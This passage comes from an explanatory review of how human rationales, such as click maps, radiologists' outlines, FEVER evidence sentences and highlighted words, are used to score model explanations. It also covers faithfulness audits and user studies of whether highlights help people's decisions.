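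Fel and colleagues instead penalised differences between a model's gradient and the click maps. For one model, ViT, alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. As with attention trained on highlights, the rise in alignment is weak evidence that the model uses different parts of the image. The fragment test gives better evidence, because the trained ViT's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels in a pattern closer to that of humans, which its training had not required.

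### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

Medical studies often use doctors' outlines as the reference. Saporta and colleagues trained networks to detect ten conditions in chest X-rays, including collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart and the presence of support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each condition to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists did the same, to show how closely a second expert would match it. Of the seven explanation methods tested, Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a network's later layers, matched the reference best overall.

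Averaged over the ten conditions, Grad-CAM's IoU was about a quarter lower than the second group's (26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. The gap was generally largest for conditions that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM located conditions better when the model was more confident.

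However, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists' for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. This is probably because the edges of these areas are unclear, so two experts draw them differently and a broad blob overlaps with the reference fairly well. Grad-CAM's hit rate was never significantly better than the radiologists'.

Saporta and colleagues left out images where the network had missed the condition, which favours the models because Grad-CAM was not tested on those errors. The radiologists had an advantage too, because they knew which conditions were present before they drew anything.

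A low localisation score can have several causes, as the results for support devices show. The networks detected these devices almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. A coarse heat map can't follow a thin tube, and its peak can easily fall just outside one. The network might also recognise a device from one end, or rely on some other sign that the patient is seriously ill. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Digitally removing the tube and checking whether the prediction changes would help to distinguish these possibilities.

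Their outlines are still in use. *MedicalPatchNet* scores its explanations by hit rate on the same ten conditions, with the radiologists as a benchmark. Other medical papers draw stronger conclusions from such scores. *ReViT-RF*, which classifies lung tumours, presents IoU and the pointing game as measures of how reliable its Grad-CAM explanations are. But a heat map that located tumours without using the classifier would score well on both.

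*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game score of 0.91 for its heat maps, and also tests whether they help radiologists. Three radiologists read 912 scans, first without the maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Some of that gain may come from seeing the same scans a second time. The rest could come from the maps pointing to the tumour, whether or not the model used that region.

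### Parts, backgrounds and neighbouring pixels

The outline of a whole object is a poor reference for the features that identify it. Suppose a dog's face takes up a quarter of its outline, and a model recognises the dog entirely by its face. A perfect explanation would highlight only the face, so its IoU with the outline would be 0.25. In the pointing game it would score a hit, but so would an explanation that wrongly pointed to the tail. Linsley and colleagues found that training on click maps raised the IoU between their model's attention and object outlines from 0.03 to 0.26, and they treat this as a gain in interpretability. The increase shows that the attention moved onto the objects, but since people mostly click on parts, a model that imitated them exactly would still score well below 1.

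Evidence can also lie outside the object's outline. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a model that does this properly has to use the edges of the ribcage. An explanation that marks those edges loses points because they are outside the outline of the heart. In photographs, it is harder to decide whether the background should count as evidence. Water is fair evidence that a blurry shape is a boat, but a classifier that relied on water would fail on a boat on a trailer. Scoring against an outline treats the water as an error in both cases, just as it would a hospital tag on an X-ray.

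Removing a single pixel from an image almost never matters, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information, whereas removing a single word such as "not" from a text can reverse its meaning. If an explanation marked every second pixel of a dog in a checkerboard pattern, a person could still recognise the dog, but the IoU with its outline would be 0.5. Shrinking maps to a coarse grid reduces this problem, and Fel and colleagues trained their models to match people's maps at several resolutions at once.

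Coarser maps don't settle how much of an image a reference should include. Das and colleagues point out that if a region is sufficient to answer a question, any larger region that contains it is sufficient too. They consider the obvious fix, asking for the smallest sufficient region, ill-defined for pixels, because people could still answer after random pixels were blacked out from almost any region. They leave open what units would work better. Named parts, such as a face or a wheel, are one candidate, because people can agree on where a wheel is, and a researcher can cover it up to see whether the model still recognises the car.

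## What human rationales can soundly be used to measure

Human rationales are a proper target for tasks that require a system to supply evidence along with its answer. A journalist who reads that a claim is false needs to see the sentences that refute it, regardless of how the system reached its verdict. Comparing the system's sentences with the ones people chose tests whether it supplied that evidence.

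### Finding evidence

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators label 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and record the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted them. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system meets two conditions:

- It gives the correct label.
- It returns at least one complete set of evidence sentences, unless the correct label is "not enough information".

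One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The evidence is two sentences from different articles, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other stating that this county is the most populous. A system that returns only one gets no credit, even if its label is right. Thorne and colleagues' own system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to supply the evidence.

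Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report how 23 teams did on this score. These are three of the teams and the organisers' baseline:

| System | Rank | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 1 | 42% | 71% | 0.53 | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 2 | 22% | 83% | 0.35 | 67.6% | 62.5% |
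| Papelo | 4 | 92% | 50% | 0.65 | 61.1% | 57.4% |
| Baseline | 20 | 11% | 48% | 0.18 | 48.8% | 27.5% |

Papelo had the best evidence F1 of any team but came fourth, because the FEVER score doesn't penalize extra evidence sentences. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later benchmark that includes tables, also leaves precision out of its score, because annotators are unlikely to have found all the evidence. It instead limits systems to five sentences and 25 table cells.

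The score still needs a baseline. Answering "not enough information" every time earns 33.3%, because a third of the test claims have that label and require no evidence. Eight of the 23 teams scored lower.

The reference also has gaps. After the competition, volunteers checked evidence that systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of evidence and 87 claims that annotators had wrongly labelled as lacking enough information. The organisers favoured claims that many systems had apparently got wrong, so gaps are probably less common in the dataset as a whole. They planned to add the new evidence to the test set, which is a good approach when systems can sometimes improve on the reference.

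Matching exact sentences works only when everyone searches the same documents. In AVeriTeC, systems check real claims using the web. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen et al., 2024) required a correct verdict and evidence above a quality threshold. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), the next competition used a language model to split the reference evidence into single facts and measure how many a system had covered. A system can then cite a different web page, but it still loses points for an equally good but different line of argument. *Ev2R* (2024), which introduced this measure, also had people rate whether the evidence was relevant to the claim, even if it was not in the reference.

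In medicine, unnecessary evidence can matter more, because someone has to read it. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) presents 134 cases that pair patients' questions with hospital notes. According to *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), experts marked each sentence of the notes as essential, supplementary or not relevant. One task in the 2026 competition described in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) was to find the minimal set of supporting sentences, scored by F1 pooled over all cases. Suppose a note has three essential and two supplementary sentences, and a system cites all five. Its F1 is 0.75 if only essential sentences count as correct and 1 if both kinds do, so researchers need to say which rule they used.

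None of these scores shows that a system based its answer on the evidence it returned. The system could guess a label from the wording of the claim and look up the sentences afterwards. This doesn't invalidate the FEVER score as a measure of finding evidence, because the reader can still check the sentences.

### Auditing a model's reasons

When an explanation differs from a human rationale, the explanation may be poor, the model may be inaccurate, or it may reason differently from people. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) raises this as an objection to scoring explanations against human-marked words. The objection loses much of its force if developers first establish that the explanation is faithful. The order of the steps matters:

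1. Choose the texts, including some that the model gets wrong, and explain the label that the model predicted.
2. Test several explanation methods without using human rationales, for example with planted shortcuts and by deleting words. Choose the method and its settings from these results alone.
3. Compare the chosen method's explanations with human rationales, alongside a random baseline and the agreement between people.
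4. Read the words that the model relied on but no annotator marked, and decide whether they are overlooked evidence, misread evidence or a shortcut.
5. Replace the suspicious words and check whether the prediction changes.
6. Fix the model and repeat the audit with an explanation method that played no part in the fix.

Developers who compare explanations with human rationales before testing faithfulness may choose a method that hides the model's shortcuts. An attempted fix may also change the explanation more than the model. Dembinsky and colleagues found that gains in plausibility carried over unevenly between gradient-based explanations and those that work by changing the input, so using both kinds would help show whether the model itself had improved.

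Two film reviews in Nguyen (2018), *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, show why someone has to read the words that annotators leave unmarked. A classifier wrongly labelled both reviews positive. In the first, the important words included "funniest" and "hilarious", which the reviewer had used to praise Steve Martin before criticising the film. In the second, they included "quentin" and "clint", names the classifier had learned to associate with positive reviews. An annotator looking for evidence of a negative opinion would mark none of these words, so overlap with the human rationale would be low in both cases. But the model misread real praise in the first review and used a shortcut in the second, and a developer would need different training data to fix each problem.

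Faithfulness is easy to test for some models. Nguyen also used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, so the exact contribution of every word is known. Any difference between those contributions and a human rationale then comes from the model or the annotator, not the explanation method.

### Helping people use a model

Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, define usefulness as what an explanation adds to the prediction alone when someone makes a decision. They suggest measuring overlap with human rationales in the short term but developing measures based on people's judgements and behaviour. Overlap can stand in for usefulness only if human rationales help people decide and explanations that match them better help more.

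People tend to prefer explanations from models trained on human rationales. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained one neural network to predict which sentences of a film review people had marked as rationales, and another to learn its attention from the labels alone. Crowd workers saw each network's top three sentences for 166 reviews and chose the set that better supported the label. They preferred the network trained on human rationales for 43% of reviews and the other for 20%, and rated the two equal for 36%.

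This result measures how convincing the highlights were, not whether they helped anyone. Strout and colleagues also showed workers only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When both were wrong, the network trained on human rationales tended to highlight support for the wrong label, while the other network more often highlighted support for the correct one. That observation rests on very few cases, since the published accuracies imply that both networks got only about nine of the 200 test reviews wrong.

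Nguyen gave people the harder task of guessing a classifier's prediction from a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted. On film reviews, they were right 52% of the time when the words were random and 80% to 87% when explanation methods chose the words. Wrong predictions were the most informative. When the classifier had called a positive review negative, 36% of guesses were right with ten random words highlighted, compared with 78% with the ten words whose removal most affected the prediction.

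People's guesses agreed only moderately with automatic tests of faithfulness. On film reviews, the correlation between the accuracy of the guesses and the effect of deleting the highlighted words was between 0.15 and 0.37. One problem was that people didn't understand some of the classifier's reasons. For example, it assigned an email from an atheism newsgroup to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary", but most people guessed atheism.

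Highlights also did little to help people predict or exploit a more complex model in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Participants tried to edit texts to make a BERT classifier less confident. Practising with highlighted texts didn't improve their results, but seeing the overall word weights of a simpler model trained to imitate BERT did.

### Highlights and people's decisions

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether highlights improve decisions. They asked 480 people to estimate what share of readers would call a comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. Each person judged 48 comments under one of six conditions, with 80 people per condition. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their model got wrong, and the model alone chose the correct range only 37.5% of the time.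 The table shows five of the conditions:

| What people saw besides the comment | Accuracy | Toxicity underestimated | Toxicity overestimated | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

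None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, though the study could have missed effects smaller than five percentage points. Adding highlights to the prediction saved people about two seconds per comment. Highlights without a prediction made people underestimate toxicity more often, probably because they paid less attention to the rest of the comment. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies, likewise worried that readers may assume unmarked text is fine.

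These results count against using overlap as a measure of usefulness. The researchers chose their highlighting system partly because in earlier tests its highlights had matched well with the personal attacks that people marked, but it didn't improve accuracy. Highlighting toxic keywords worked about as well, though the keywords came from a separate, simpler model.

Written explanations may help more with this kind of task. In Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues' *BiasX*, expert-written explanations of a comment's implied bias improved people's judgements of hard toxic examples by 7.2%, and machine-written ones improved them by 2.4%. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake reviews, mostly disliked word highlighting, and some wanted a note on why the highlighted words mattered.

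Highlights can also make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked language models' answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic and reading questions. Some saw answers in which the model had highlighted the key facts, and others saw the same answers without highlights. With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognised 84% of correct answers instead of 79%, but caught only 55% of wrong answers instead of 72%.

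Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Highlights raise students' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points when the model is right and lower it by 17.4 when it is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than 17.4 / (17.4 + 5.7) = 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, but students would accept about 4.5 wrong answers per 100 instead of 2.8. A hospital might reasonably reject highlights because of those extra wrong answers.

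Showing people evidence without arguing for an answer seems safer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw three paragraphs retrieved by keyword matching, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The published figures don't state how many wrong answers people caught, but if that share is *c*, then accuracy − acceptance rate = 0.3 × (2*c* − 1), which gives the last column:

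| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, so accuracy alone would not have shown how many errors the explanations led people to miss. The researchers had told the language model to justify each answer, which probably made its explanations more misleading than those of a model asked to look for mistakes.

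People also say they value evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. They rated the underlying documents the most useful information whether the verdict was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation.

A user study could test the value of human rationales by showing the human highlights to one group of participants. If the highlights don't improve that group's decisions, there is little to gain from having a model imitate them. Even if a model's explanations do improve decisions, they may be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

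### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation that compares explanations with human rationales should report:

- the instructions and marking tool, including whether annotators saw the label in advance
- how many people marked each text, and their relevant background
- how the researchers combined people's marks, if they did
- how well people match one another, scored in the same way as the model
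- the scores for random marking and for marking every word
- separate results for right and wrong predictions
- a faithfulness test that doesn't use human rationales

Evidence retrieval doesn't need the faithfulness test, and a claim about helping users needs a user study as well.

Suppose researchers compare two explanation methods on 1,000 film reviews, of which a classifier labels 800 correctly. Three students from a pool of 30 at one university mark each review. They see the correct label and drag the cursor across all the words and phrases that support it, marking 20% of the text on average. The researchers score each method against each student separately and average the results. Both methods mark as many words as the students do. To test faithfulness, the researchers hide the words each method marked and count how often the prediction changes, using a classifier also trained on incomplete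 texts.

| Words chosen by | Token F1, right predictions | Token F1, wrong predictions | Right predictions changed | Wrong predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 0.60 | 0.60 | 42% | 12% |
| Method A | 0.58 | 0.57 | 40% | 11% |
| Method B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 55% | 63% |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8% | 9% |

Marking every word would give a token F1 of 0.33.

The researchers can conclude that method A highlights film reviews almost the way these students do. They can't assume it would match older readers as well, or students using a tool that only lets them click on single words.

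Method A's higher average F1 over all the reviews (0.58, versus 0.41 for method B) doesn't show that it explains the classifier better, because hiding method B's words changes more predictions. Of the 200 wrong predictions, hiding method A's words changes 22, compared with 18 for random words, so method A reveals almost nothing about why the classifier makes mistakes.

Method B does much better on the faithfulness test, so its low overlap on wrong predictions is evidence that the classifier relies mostly on words the students didn't mark when it is wrong. The table doesn't show whether these words are shortcuts, like "quentin", or misread praise, like "hilarious". The researchers would have to read the words and test replacements to find out.

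The table also can't show which method would help people catch the classifier's mistakes. Method A is less faithful but might do better, because it marks evidence for the correct label even when the classifier is wrong, which could make a reader question the prediction. To find out, the researchers would have to show people predictions with each method's highlights and with no highlights, and count how many wrong predictions they accept in each case.
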